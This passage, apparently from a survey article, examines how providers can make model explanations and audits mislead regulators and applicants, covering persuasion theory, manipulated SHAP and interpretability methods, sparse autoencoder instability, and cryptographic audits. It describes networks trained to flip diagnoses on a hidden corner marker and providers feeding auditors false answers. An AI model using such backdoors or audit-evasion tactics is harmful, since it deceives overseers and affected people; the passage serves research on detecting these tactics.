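| Verifiable disclosure | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Commitment to the best rule | 30 | 30 | 70 |

Under the company's rule, the regulator decides correctly no more often than it would with no report. The report is informative, since a report of "unfair" is always true, but the company chose the rule so that it gets all the benefit.

The company cannot achieve an approval rate above 0.6. The regulator's probability that a model is fair must average 0.3 across the reports, so the highest possible approval rate is $\mu/q$, where $\mu$ is the initial probability and $q$ is the threshold for approval. A regulator who required a probability of 0.9 would approve only a third of the models, including about 3 of the 70 unfair ones. The company's gain also depends on the regulator making a yes-or-no decision. If the regulator charged a fee proportional to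 the probability of unfairness, the expected fee would be the same under every reporting rule.

A company could apply such a rule without lying. It could choose an explanation method that never flags a fair model but misses 3 in 7 unfair ones, announce that it will test its model with that method, and publish the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that letting the company withhold results makes no difference, provided that whatever it reports is verifiable and the regulator knows which test it chose. So fixing the explanation method in advance, which would prevent a bank from cherry-picking, protects the recipient only if someone other than the provider chooses it.

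### Where real explanations depart from the model

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the company cannot distort or conceal the result it obtains. They consider this realistic where the law requires disclosure or where researchers must register a study before starting it, as with clinical trials. Most providers of explanations face no such constraint and can present only the explanations that suit them.

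*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) studies the cases in between. In its model, a sender announces a rule but, with some probability, can secretly replace it after learning the truth. With the numbers from the regulator example and unverifiable reports, the company cannot persuade the regulator at all if that probability is above 3/7, because too many of the "fair" reports would come from companies that had switched rules. Below 3/7, the company can compensate by announcing a stricter rule and still reach an approval rate of 0.6.

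Fréchette and colleagues tested the model in a laboratory. In the set-up described in a presentation by Frechette (2017), an urn held two blue balls and one red one. The receiver won $2 for guessing the colour of the drawn ball, and the sender won $2 if the receiver guessed red. As the theory predicts, more commitment led senders to reveal more when they could lie and less when they could only tell the truth or stay silent. The theory also predicts that the two conditions should be equally informative under full commitment, but receivers learned more when senders could not lie. The researchers attribute much of this to senders who ignored their power to commit. A company with specialists would probably make fewer such mistakes. The finding still supports rules that make misreporting harder, even where the theory implies such rules are unnecessary.

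In earlier experiments that Fréchette and colleagues review, recipients also made mistakes. They trusted unverifiable messages too much and were not suspicious enough of silence. The limit of 0.6 applies only if the regulator allows for the company's motives. A regulator who took every report of "fair" at face value would give the company no reason to report anything else, and so would approve every model.

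Other departures work against the provider. The best rule leaves the regulator exactly at its threshold, so a small misjudgement can lose its approval. If the regulator's initial estimate were 0.29 instead of 0.30, the report would raise it only to 0.49 and the approval rate would drop to zero. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, studies a prosecutor who does not know the judge's initial estimate. Robertson finds that the prosecutor can still benefit when the judge gives a wrongful conviction more weight than a just verdict, but only if the prosecutor does not underestimate how much more. A cautious company would mislabel fewer than 3 in 7 unfair models, to leave a margin.

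### Advice that a bank wants applicants to follow

The same theory can describe a provider that wants something useful to the recipient. For example, Slivkins's *Exploration and Persuasion* (2021) analyses a well-meaning recommendation site that must withhold some information so that a few users will try options from which everyone can learn.

Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse*, apply it to a bank that keeps its scoring rule secret but advises applicants on how to improve. The bank would like them to pay off debt. It commits to a policy for giving advice before it trains its model, and applicants know the policy. In the paper's simplest example, paying off debt costs the applicant $c$, approval is worth 2 more than refusal, and there are three possibilities. The applicant's score may be too low for the payment to help, high enough without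 it, or in a middle range where the payment secures the loan. The bank always recommends payment in the middle range. In the other two cases it recommends payment with probability

$$p = \min\left\{\frac{m\,(2-c)}{c\,(1-m)},\; 1\right\},$$

where $m$ is the probability of the middle range. At this level, following the advice is still worthwhile on average.

Suppose $m = 0.2$ and $c = 0.5$, which gives $p = 0.75$:

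| What the bank reveals | Chance that the applicant pays off debt | Applicant's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0 |
| The exact scoring rule | 20% | 0.3 |
| A recommendation | 80% | 0 |

The bank does four times as well as it would with full disclosure. Harris and colleagues prove that its advantage over both alternatives can be almost as large as the model allows. They also state that applicants are never worse off in expectation. In this example, that holds compared with no advice, but the applicant would have done better with full disclosure. Three in four of those who follow the recommendation pay off debt without affecting the decision. They may benefit in other ways, since Harris and colleagues assume that creditworthiness is good for the applicant too, but the calculation does not include this.

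They tested the general method on data from 9,282 people with home equity credit lines. They trained a model on four features, and each simulated applicant could take an action tied to one of those features or do nothing. The best advice policy served the bank at least as well as full disclosure or silence in every setting, and its advantage was larger when applicants knew less about the model. This confirms the theory for applicants who behave as it assumes, but does not show that real people would follow the advice. The method also requires a linear scoring rule, known costs for each applicant, and private recommendations, because applicants who compared theirs might be able to reconstruct the rule.

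### Explanations that do not lead people to harm themselves

This bank would fail the standard set in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls a response non-harmful if it leaves the person at least as well off as doing nothing would, after subtracting the cost of the change.

Even an accurate explanation can fail this test. In one of their examples, an insurer predicts a customer's risk as $g(x) = x^2$. The customer has $x = 5$, so the predicted risk is 25. The insurer explains this prediction with the line tangent to the curve at that point, $f(x) = 10x - 25$. According to the line, moving to $x = 2$ would lower the prediction by 30. The customer makes the change at a cost of 27, expecting a net gain of 3. But the prediction falls by only 21, from 25 to 4, and the customer loses 6. The line matches the curve's slope at $x = 5$, but the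 curve flattens as $x$ falls.

Vo and colleagues prove that a simplified model $f$ is safe for every possible cost of change only if it never overstates the improvement:

$$f(x_0) - f(x) \le g(x_0) - g(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } g(x) < g(x_0),$$

where $x_0$ is the person's current position. LIME and SHAP do not guarantee this. As Bilodeau and colleagues found, SHAP may not even indicate which way to move. For the model $x_1 - x_2^2$ and a person at $(16, 4)$, the attribution of the second feature is −3 if that feature ranges evenly from 2 to 5 in the background data and +12 if it ranges from 2 to 8. In both cases, raising the feature lowers the output.

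The proposed remedy is to recommend one specific change and state the exact prediction that would follow, as a counterfactual explanation does. The person can then decide whether the improvement is worth making the change. Such recommendations can also produce any non-harmful response that another explanation could, because the provider can recommend the change that the other explanation would have led the person to make. To do this in practice, the provider needs to know enough about people to predict which ones will respond alike.

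In a simulation by Vo and colleagues with 100 people and a curved model, LIME led 95% of them to make themselves worse off, and a more detailed local approximation did the same to 49%. Recommendations left nobody worse off, even when they were generated at random, because the simulation assumed that people either accept a recommendation or do nothing. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that recommendations are safe than that approximations are dangerous.

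Vo and colleagues also trained a model and its recommendations together, to make the provider's predictions accurate after people had responded to the recommendations. On German Credit data with simulated applicants, this method had an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 for standard counterfactuals. Of the applicants, 84% followed its advice, compared with 100% for standard counterfactuals.

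The no-harm standard is useful but modest. A bank could tell an applicant to reach an income of £60,000 when £45,000 would be enough, and the advice would still meet the standard if the loan was worth the extra effort. The standard also does not help someone who wants to know whether the bank discriminates.

### Choosing which facts to show

An explanation can also inform a person who makes the final decision, such as a manager who reads a summary of a job application. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study an algorithm that has access to all the features of a case and shows the reader at most $k$ of them. The algorithm's designer and the reader both want the reader to have an accurate picture of the case. A naive reader learns only from the values shown, while a sophisticated reader also considers why the algorithm chose those features.

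Suppose a case consists of two independent yes-or-no facts and the algorithm may show only one. If it shows the first whenever the two facts match and the second whenever they differ, a sophisticated reader, who takes the rule into account, can work out both. A naive reader learns one fact and has to guess the other. Such a rule can be very bad for naive readers if one fact matters much more than the other, because half of the time they see only the minor one. Guo and Spiess also prove that finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), even if the algorithm shows only one feature. For naive readers, a computer can find the best choice by trying every small set of features. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers.

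They tested this on survey data for 1,521 homes around Minneapolis, each with 44 characteristics including its market value, which the algorithm could not show. Simulated naive readers estimated the value and the other characteristics. An error of 1 is what they would make with no information:

| What the reader sees | Error |
|---|---|
| The same 10 features for every home | 0.385 |
| 10 features chosen for each home | 0.160 |
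| All 43 features other than the value | 0.236 |
| Features chosen for each home until another would increase the error | 0.132 |

Readers estimated home values better with 10 well-chosen features than with all 43. Guo and Spiess explain that weakly related features added noise to the estimates. But the algorithm had access to each home's value when it chose the features, so it could pick those that would move a naive reader's estimate towards that value. An algorithm without that access would have less of an advantage.

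A seller could use the same ability to pick true facts that make a buyer overestimate a home's value. Guo and Spiess acknowledge that a designer with different aims could deceive readers through the choice of features, and leave that case to future work. The experiment shows that a selection of true facts can strongly influence a reader who does not consider what was left out.

### Gaming as a reason to say less

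Providers have a legitimate reason to withhold information, because recipients can use an explanation to game the model, improving their score without improving what it is supposed to measure. Suppose a bank's model relies on an applicant's account balance on the day they apply. An applicant who learned this could borrow £5,000 from a relative for a day. If many applicants did this, the bank would approve more people who cannot repay, and the balance would stop being a useful predictor. Harris and colleagues give the similar example of a business that manipulates its financial records to look more profitable.

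Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that people can game a model only in a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. Whether they can depends on how closely the features relate to what should decide the outcome, how easily people can alter them, and whether the alterations lead to wrong decisions. For example, a loan applicant can inflate a bank balance with borrowed money without becoming a safer borrower. A history of repaying loans on time is hard to fake, and someone who builds one up in response to an explanation has probably become a safer borrower. Applicants cannot easily change their age. The argument therefore justifies keeping some features secret, but not a whole model.

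Secrecy can also hurt the bank. Harris and colleagues cite research finding that when people have to guess how a model works, small errors in their guesses can make the model much less accurate.

The larger objection is that a provider with something to hide can use the same excuse. Strandburg told NYU Law that she and Cofone suspected the gaming argument sometimes served to avoid a debate about trade secrecy. Disclosure theory shows why the excuse can work. Suppose that 60% of models are fair, and that the regulator approves a silent company if its model is at least as likely to be fair as not. If every company with a fair model proves it, silence reveals unfairness. But if 80% of those companies stay silent for fear of gaming, the probability that a silent company's model is fair is

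$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4} \approx 0.55,$$

and the regulator approves all the unfair models too. If only half of them stay silent, the probability is 0.43 and the excuse fails. Unfair companies benefit from the excuse only when enough fair ones use it.

In a later article, *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) propose a test for when a decision-maker should have to disclose despite such concerns, to whom and in what form. The test depends on how accurately the model's features stand in for what should matter, and on the pattern of the model's errors. They argue that the types of error and the distribution of outcomes across groups can reveal whether a decision-maker is using secrecy to hide bias or poor work. The audience matters because applicants could use the details to game the model, which is a much stronger reason to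 withhold them from applicants than from an auditor.

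## Whether explanations that look inside the model are harder to manipulate

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations depend only on a model's outputs, and providers can use all of them to mislead people. This may be because these methods ignore the model's internal mechanism. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) similarly object that LIME and counterfactuals do not show how a model's internal structure turns inputs into outputs, so they give little basis for predicting what the model will do in new situations. They recommend mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal parts and how they work together, much as biologists study an organism.

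As an argument about manipulation, the diagnosis has three premises:

1. An input-output explainer gives the same explanation for any two models that compute the same function, however they compute it.
2. Providers exploit this to produce misleading explanations.
3. An explanation of the mechanism would expose what they did.

The first premise is true by definition, but the second is mostly false. The provider of the two-switch model changed the function's output on an input that never occurs, and SHAP correctly reflected the change. A provider who changes the mechanism but leaves every output the same cannot alter a SHAP explanation.

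Explanations of a model's mechanism can be manipulated without changing any of its decisions. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who fails an income check or a postcode check, and its program stops at the first failure. If the program checks income first, the explanation for refusing an applicant who fails both checks is her income. If the bank reverses the order, the explanation is her postcode. Every possible applicant gets the same decision under either order. Both explanations are accurate, but the bank chooses which one she receives.

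### What someone who reads the computation can find

The third premise has better support. Anyone who can read the computation of Slack and colleagues' two-rule models will see that race or gender decides the outcome whenever the detector classifies an input as real. Reading the computation also shows which of two switches a model uses when the two always match, which no record of its decisions could reveal.

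The parts of a large neural network aren't labelled, so researchers have to work out what they do. Kästner and Crook describe a success with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A heatmap could have shown that the label mattered, but not why CLIP relied on it. Researchers then found neurons inside the model that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and made similar ones predictable. This is good evidence that studying the mechanism can explain a failure, but weaker evidence that such explanations resist manipulation, because nobody had tried to hide those neurons.

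### Using internal weights is not enough

Researchers have manipulated several explanation methods that look inside the model. For example, Heo and colleagues fooled Grad-CAM and LRP by retraining networks, and Dombrowski and colleagues fooled guided backpropagation by changing only the image.

A defender of the diagnosis could reply that these methods use the mechanism without describing it, because they reduce the whole computation to one number per pixel, which does not show what any internal part did. The reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claim to explanations that describe the model's steps.

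Projected gradients, conditional Shapley values and Rule of Thumb remove one route to manipulation by restricting explanations to real data. They do this without looking inside the model, but they can attribute importance to features the model does not use. Looking inside the model can distinguish the features it uses from those that are only correlated with them.

### Matching the model's own steps

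Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out what a description of the mechanism has to achieve. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its steps match the model's too. For each layer $i$, the explanation predicts the values $s_i$ that the network should compute there, and these must be close to the real values $x_i$:

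$$s_i \approx x_i \quad \text{for every layer } i \text{ and for inputs from a given set of data } D.$$

A surrogate that agrees with every decision can fail this test completely. If $D$ contains only real inputs, a faithful explanation of the model with two rules could leave out the decoy rule's effect on decisions, because it has none on those inputs. But the explanation would have to include the detector, which runs on every input, and a reader who learned that a credit model checks whether its inputs are real would want to know why.

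A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), gives four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation. It must be about the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and make predictions that could turn out false. Even accurate SHAP values do not trace such a chain.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to match the model's internal values and also to compress the computation into something people can understand, since a complete printout of those values would match perfectly but explain nothing to a person. They acknowledge that this depends on the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn. Some networks may instead have memorised answers or learned a collection of faulty shortcuts.

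*Position* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as a successful and exact way to discover causes within a model's computation, but AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that the field's findings have repeatedly caused excitement and that none has held up over time. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as exact. Researchers can record every value inside a network and change any of them, but uncertainty arises when they summarise those values in terms a person can follow.

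### Whether agreement between methods is evidence

An alternative is to trust an explanation when several methods support it. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, the philosophers Annika Schuster and Florian Boge argue that this is only the second step, because methods can agree and all be wrong. Each method must first be consistent by itself. Let $z$ be an input together with its output, and $X(z)$ the method's explanation of it. Similar cases should get similar explanations and different cases different ones:

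$$d'(z_i,z_j) < \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d\bigl(X(z_i),X(z_j)\bigr) < \delta, \qquad d'(z_i,z_j) > \varepsilon' \;\Rightarrow\; d\bigl(X(z_i),X(z_j)\bigr) > \delta',$$

where $d'$ and $d$ measure distance between cases and between explanations. The same conditions apply to pairs of models. The second condition rules out methods that are stable because they hardly depend on the model. Schuster and Boge cite an experiment in which several kinds of heatmap looked strikingly similar for a trained network and for one with random weights. Agreement between such heatmaps would be worth very little.

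Schuster and Boge's conditions conflict with explanatory faithfulness in the cases that matter most for manipulation. Schuster and Boge suggest that one can usually compare two models by their outputs. If only real inputs are used, a model that reads switch 1 and a model that reads switch 2 are identical by that measure, so a consistent method must explain them alike, but an explanatorily faithful method must explain them differently. Schuster and Boge also allow for comparisons that take a model's architecture into account, and an auditor looking for hidden rules would need one.

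Agreement between methods is also strong evidence only if they fail independently. Suppose each of six methods has a 30% chance of missing a feature that the model uses. If their errors are independent, the chance that all six miss it is $0.3^6$, or about 0.07%. But if there is a 10% chance that the provider has trained the model in a way that misleads all six, the chance that all six miss the feature rises to about 10%.

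Dimanov and colleagues retrained models so that gender fell in the rankings of all six explanation methods they tried. Five of the six, including the version of SHAP they used, calculate attributions from gradients, which the retraining directly penalised. The six low rankings for gender are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to six. LIME, the only method that did not use gradients, was also misled.

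Explanation methods can also agree with each other and be right about the model while its decisions remain unfair. Dimanov and colleagues describe a model that does not use age, applied to one young person and four older people. It approves both older people who deserve approval but refuses the young person, who also deserves it. Every method should assign age zero importance, and so would a complete description of the model's mechanism, so the unfairness is visible only in the outcomes.

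### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

In large language models, most attempts to describe the mechanism rely on a second network. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's internal state $H$ and rebuilds it from a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time:

$$\text{SAE}(H) = W^{\text{dec}}\,\phi\bigl(W^{\text{enc}}H + b^{\text{enc}}\bigr) + b^{\text{dec}} \approx H.$$

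Training sets the weights $W$ and offsets $b$, and the function $\phi$ switches most units off. Another language model labels each unit by summarising the texts that activate it. A transcoder has the same form, but it is trained to reproduce the effect of one of the model's processing steps on $H$. Researchers call the units features, but the term "sparse features" avoids confusing these internal patterns with input variables such as income.

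Both are surrogates for part of a model, so an explanation based on them can be wrong in the way other surrogates can. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable they are when someone rewords a sentence. For each wording, they took the 20 most active sparse features and calculated the overlap, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. The table gives the overlap at the layer where it was lowest:

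| Model | Stand-in | One synonym changed | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.56 | 0.21 |
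| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.12 |

An overlap of 0.27 means that about 8 or 9 of the 20 features stayed the same, and 0.05 means about 2. GPT-2's autoencoder had much worse results than the others. With Gemma 2's autoencoder, about 15 of the 20 features stayed the same after a change of one synonym, and about 10 did after a full rephrasing. Neither type of stand-in was consistently more stable than the other. The true worst case could be lower than any of these figures, because there may be worse rewordings that the tests didn't find. All of the models are also small by current standards.

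Some of the change was probably correct. The underlying model's next-word prediction changed in 21% of the cases with a single synonym, and a faithful account of the model's computation should change when the computation does. Some replacements may also have altered the meaning, because the synonyms came from WordNet, a dictionary that lists words for every sense of a term. The overlap figures do not separate these cases from those in which the model's prediction stayed the same. They show that sparse features are less stable than their readable labels suggest, but not how much of the instability comes from the autoencoder.

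Ladner and Althoff tried to separate the two by measuring how far the stand-in can depart from the model. They looked for the smallest $\delta$ such that

$$\|H - \text{SAE}(H)\|_\infty \le \delta$$

for every internal state in a region around the original sentence and its rewordings. The left-hand side is the largest error in any single component of the state. In GPT-2, the guaranteed limit on this error was worse at later layers. Retraining one of its autoencoders with this limit in mind lowered $\delta$ by about 90%, and fewer sparse features were active at a time. Yet they could still guarantee that only 2 or 3 of the top 20 would survive a rewording. Since the retrained autoencoder follows the model much more closely, Ladner and Althoff attribute most of the remaining instability to GPT-2 itself.

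Rewording is only one source of instability. Ladner and Althoff cite research in which autoencoders trained on the same model and data learned different features. They also cite research in which autoencoders trained on random networks scored about as well for interpretability as those trained on real ones. Schuster and Boge describe this second failure in heatmaps. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

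### Circuits and how researchers choose between them

Another approach is to look for a circuit, the small part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. Researchers collect examples of the behaviour and keep the components that seem to matter for them. The result can depend heavily on the examples, so a provider could influence it by choosing them, much as it could by choosing SHAP's background data.

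Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against this. They delete examples at random, search for the circuit again, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a component only if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the results. If $p$ is the probability of deleting each example, the circuit is then guaranteed, with 99.9% confidence, to survive any

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

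additions, removals or replacements in the set of examples. Their usual settings for images, $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, give $r = 1$. Larger sets of examples allow more, up to 59 changes.

The certified circuits were also smaller. For one image classifier, they used 34% of the components, compared with 70% for ordinary circuits. Those circuits recognised their own category in 95% of ImageNet test images, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits. In the circuit for digital watches, certification removed neurons that responded to hands and wrists.

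The accuracy figures are less reassuring than they look because Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own category, so a circuit that labelled every image a crocodile would get a perfect score on crocodiles. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. The circuits therefore agreed with the network on at most 13% of those images, so they do not describe how it reached its decisions there. The results for GPT-2 are more convincing, since the model and the circuits both answered every standard test question correctly, and the certified circuits needed 38% to 75% fewer connections than ordinary ones. The guarantee covers only changes to the examples, so it does not constrain a provider who alters the model.

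A stable circuit can still be the wrong one, and the usual test for this is unreliable. Researchers keep the circuit, replace the signals from the rest of the network, and check how close the outputs stay to the original. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits to see whether the one that scored better on this test also gave the model's answers to new questions more often (or, in one task, the correct answers). Among circuits found by four automatic methods, the better-scoring circuit did worse on the new questions in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method.

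The score and the check should sometimes disagree, because the score compares whole distributions of outputs and the check compares single answers. But how often they disagreed depended heavily on the choice of replacement signals. In a task about comparing years, Geng and colleagues made alternative circuits by swapping components in and out of a known one. The score ranked the worse circuit higher in 4% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts and in 53% when they were zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the circuit ranked higher was on average 26 percentage points worse.

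The cause is similar to SHAP's problem with impossible inputs. Replacing the outside signals can put the remaining components in a state that never arises when the whole model runs, and circuits that perform well in that state then get higher scores. Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 cases where the score had persistently led to the wrong choice, which corrected 96 of them. They had selected those cases, so the figure does not show how often the remedy would work in general. Looking inside the model therefore does not remove the off-distribution problem, which can also occur between layers.

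### Models simple enough to be their own explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, for important decisions, developers should stop explaining complex models and use ones that people can read. The objection, as *SIDEs* (2024) summarises it, is that methods for interpreting complex models necessarily give wrong explanations of how those models work. People can read a short rule list or a simple scoring system directly, so the provider has no separate explanation to manipulate.

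The usual reply is that simple models are less accurate, but Rudin disputes this, especially for tables of meaningful features such as income and age. Comparisons by Bordt and colleagues suggest that the loss of accuracy can be small for such data, since their simple models made only two or three more mistakes per hundred decisions than their complex ones. Nobody tried to find the best possible simple model in those tests, so the gap might be smaller still. A bank might still object to two or three extra mistakes per hundred decisions.

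A short list of rules about pixels does not work for images, so researchers have designed deep networks that are meant to be readable. Prototype networks compare parts of a picture with stored examples, so the explanation for identifying a bird might be that its wing resembles the wing in a training photograph. Their designers report that these networks are about as accurate as ordinary ones.

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, found that explanations based on comparing an image with stored prototypes can be nearly meaningless. They replaced the bird parts stored in three such networks with car parts and adjusted the networks to fit. Accuracy at recognising bird species fell only from 86% to 84% and from 87% to 86% in the two larger networks, but from 85% to 78% in the smallest. One network identified a bird mainly by the similarity between its eye and a car's headlight.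 These networks compare images in their internal representation, where two things can be close without looking alike to a person. When the prototypes are birds, the explanation looks sensible, so people may wrongly assume that the network relies on the same resemblance they see.

They also trained networks for medical images to change their diagnosis when a small marker appeared in a corner of the image. The networks did so for roughly 85% of the marked images, and the explanations could hide the marker's role. Baniecki and Biecek expect concept bottleneck models to resist such attacks better. These models first predict named concepts, which people have labelled in the training data, and then base the decision on those concepts. Baniecki and Biecek argue from this design that a false concept would be easier to spot than a misplaced heatmap, but they did not test this.

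Models that are simple throughout avoid the problem of hidden representations, but they can still mislead. The bank that hid gender behind income and taxes used a weighted sum with visible weights, but readers could see that the large income and tax terms nearly cancelled only if they knew how taxes depended on income. A provider can also base a readable model on a substitute for gender, such as a person's title.

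Lakkaraju and Bastani's small bail study supports Rudin more directly, because nearly all the law students who saw the discriminatory model's actual rules, without an explanation method, rejected the model.

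## What auditors can detect and what the law requires

Unlike the law students in the bail study, people outside a company rarely see its model's rules. A rejected applicant may have only one decision and one explanation. A regulator may be able to query the model, and an examiner inside the company may see its data, code and weights. More access exposes more kinds of manipulation, but a provider who knows what the auditor can see may be able to adapt the manipulation to avoid detection.

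### One decision and one explanation

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare the provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives another reason. They prove that nobody can expose such a lie from a single decision. The provider makes its real decision $y = C(x)$ with a model $C$ that uses a prohibited feature, then explains a different model $C'$ that uses only permitted features and gives the applicant the same decision. Half of all possible yes-or-no models on the permitted features give the applicant that decision, because every model that refuses her has an opposite that approves her.

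Decision trees make this easy. Suppose a bank approves men with incomes above £25,000 and women with incomes above £40,000. To explain its refusal to a woman who earns £30,000, the bank deletes the split on gender, keeps the part of the tree that applies to women, and tells her that her income is below £40,000. This explanation is true and consistent with the refusal. A man with the same income is told that he was approved because he earns more than £25,000. Only someone who sees both explanations can tell that the bank used different income thresholds.

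Le Merrer and Trédan call two such applicants an incoherent pair, because their permitted features match but their decisions differ. A model has an incoherent pair if and only if its decisions depend on a prohibited feature, so an auditor who could try every possible input would always detect such a dependence. But if the bank uses each person's title, such as Mr or Ms, instead of gender, and title is a permitted feature, no incoherent pair exists.

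Finding a pair can also take many attempts. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German Credit and swapped four sensitive features between real applicants' records. Swapping all four changed 4.25% of the decisions, and swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. At those rates, an auditor would need about 106 pairs in the first case and 1,700 in the second for a 99% chance of finding a contradiction. (The paper gives 160 and 2,555, which correspond to a 99.9% chance.) These networks depended little on the sensitive features, and an auditor would need fewer pairs for a model that relied on them more. Lies about features that decide few cases therefore tend to be the hardest to detect.

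### Pooled explanations without queries

Applicants could pool their letters, perhaps with the help of a consumer organisation. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how many letters they would need. It defines an explanation as a simple rule $g_x$ that should match the model within a region $R_x$ around the applicant. LIME and gradients roughly fit this definition, but SHAP does not, because it provides neither a region nor a rule. The auditor wants to know how many of the rules fail to match the model for more than a certain share of the people in their region.

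The number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly as $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the share of the population in the smallest region. With far fewer cases, every auditing method misjudges some model and set of explanations at least a third of the time. Auditors need this many cases because they can test a rule only on other people in the same region. If a region contains one applicant in a million, a collection of 10,000 letters will almost certainly include nobody else from it.

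Regions can be that small even for simple data. In one constructed example, the data lie on three nested spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the model separates the middle sphere from the other two. A linear rule for a point on the outer sphere must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, which is less than one case in a billion with 20 features.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that a model is trustworthy. This goes further than their theorem, since they acknowledge that when the data have few features, some methods give explanations whose regions are large enough to check. Even then, passing the check would not prove that an explanation is honest, because the check tests fidelity, not faithfulness.

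### Queries that the provider can recognise

An auditor who can query the model can ignore the explanations and compare approval rates, as Bordt and colleagues recommend. But regulators usually announce an audit, and the provider can then give the auditor different answers from those it gives customers.

A few false answers may be enough. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, show that a provider has to change at least

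$$(|d| - \varepsilon)\, n_{\min}$$

answers to pass, where $d$ is the gap in approval rates, $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap the auditor accepts and $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group in the audit. With 200 men and 200 women, two false answers can hide one percentage point.

One defence is for the auditor to test the model on cases whose correct outcomes the auditor already knows. The provider's real model should make few errors on them, so too many errors suggest that the provider has altered its answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that this defence fails if the provider knows which answers the auditor would find plausible. The provider can then give answers that look both plausible and fair, if such answers exist. The auditor therefore has to keep the known outcomes secret, which rules out public datasets.

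Even when the outcomes are secret, the auditor may miss manipulation. Let $\delta$ be the distance between the known outcomes and the nearest perfectly fair set of answers, and $\tau$ the largest error that the auditor accepts. If all plausible models are equally likely, the auditor never detects the best manipulation when $\delta = 0$ and always detects it when $\delta = \tau$. In simulated audits on census data and photographs of celebrities, providers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Larger audits of up to 5,000 cases brought the hidden gap close to zero in only one of the four settings shown, which was predicting whether a person was smiling. Unmanipulated models do this accurately enough for false answers to stand out.

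Comparing two sources is another option. In Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, the provider answers the auditor through a special interface, and the auditor also collects decisions from the service that ordinary users see. The special interface alone cannot reveal a provider that falsifies enough answers to pass. With both sources, the auditor can count mismatches. Some occur even if the provider is honest, for example because the auditor has to guess people's gender from their first names. If these honest mismatches occur at a rate $q$ and the provider falsifies a share $\gamma$ of its answers, the total rate rises to

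$$\gamma(1-q) + (1-\gamma)q.$$

For $q = 5.8\%$ and $\gamma = 32\%$, the auditor should find about 43 mismatches in 127 comparisons instead of 7. A difference this large would be almost impossible to miss, yet the paper reports a detection rate of only 70% for these figures, so its exact numbers should be read with some caution. The method also requires an estimate of $q$ that the provider cannot influence. Otherwise, the provider could pass off false answers as honest mismatches. The method also fails if the provider can recognise the auditor among its ordinary users.

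Godinot and colleagues instead hide which answers the auditor reads. The provider has to answer a large set of $N$ cases and fix its answers in advance. The auditor then looks up $n$ of them with private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that keeps the selection secret from the provider. For a few of these cases, the auditor already knows the model's real decision, so a false answer to any of them exposes the provider. To pass with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is now the accepted risk of failure, it is sufficient for the provider to falsify

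$$\left(|d| - \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\right) N_{\min}$$

answers, where $N_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group in the full set.

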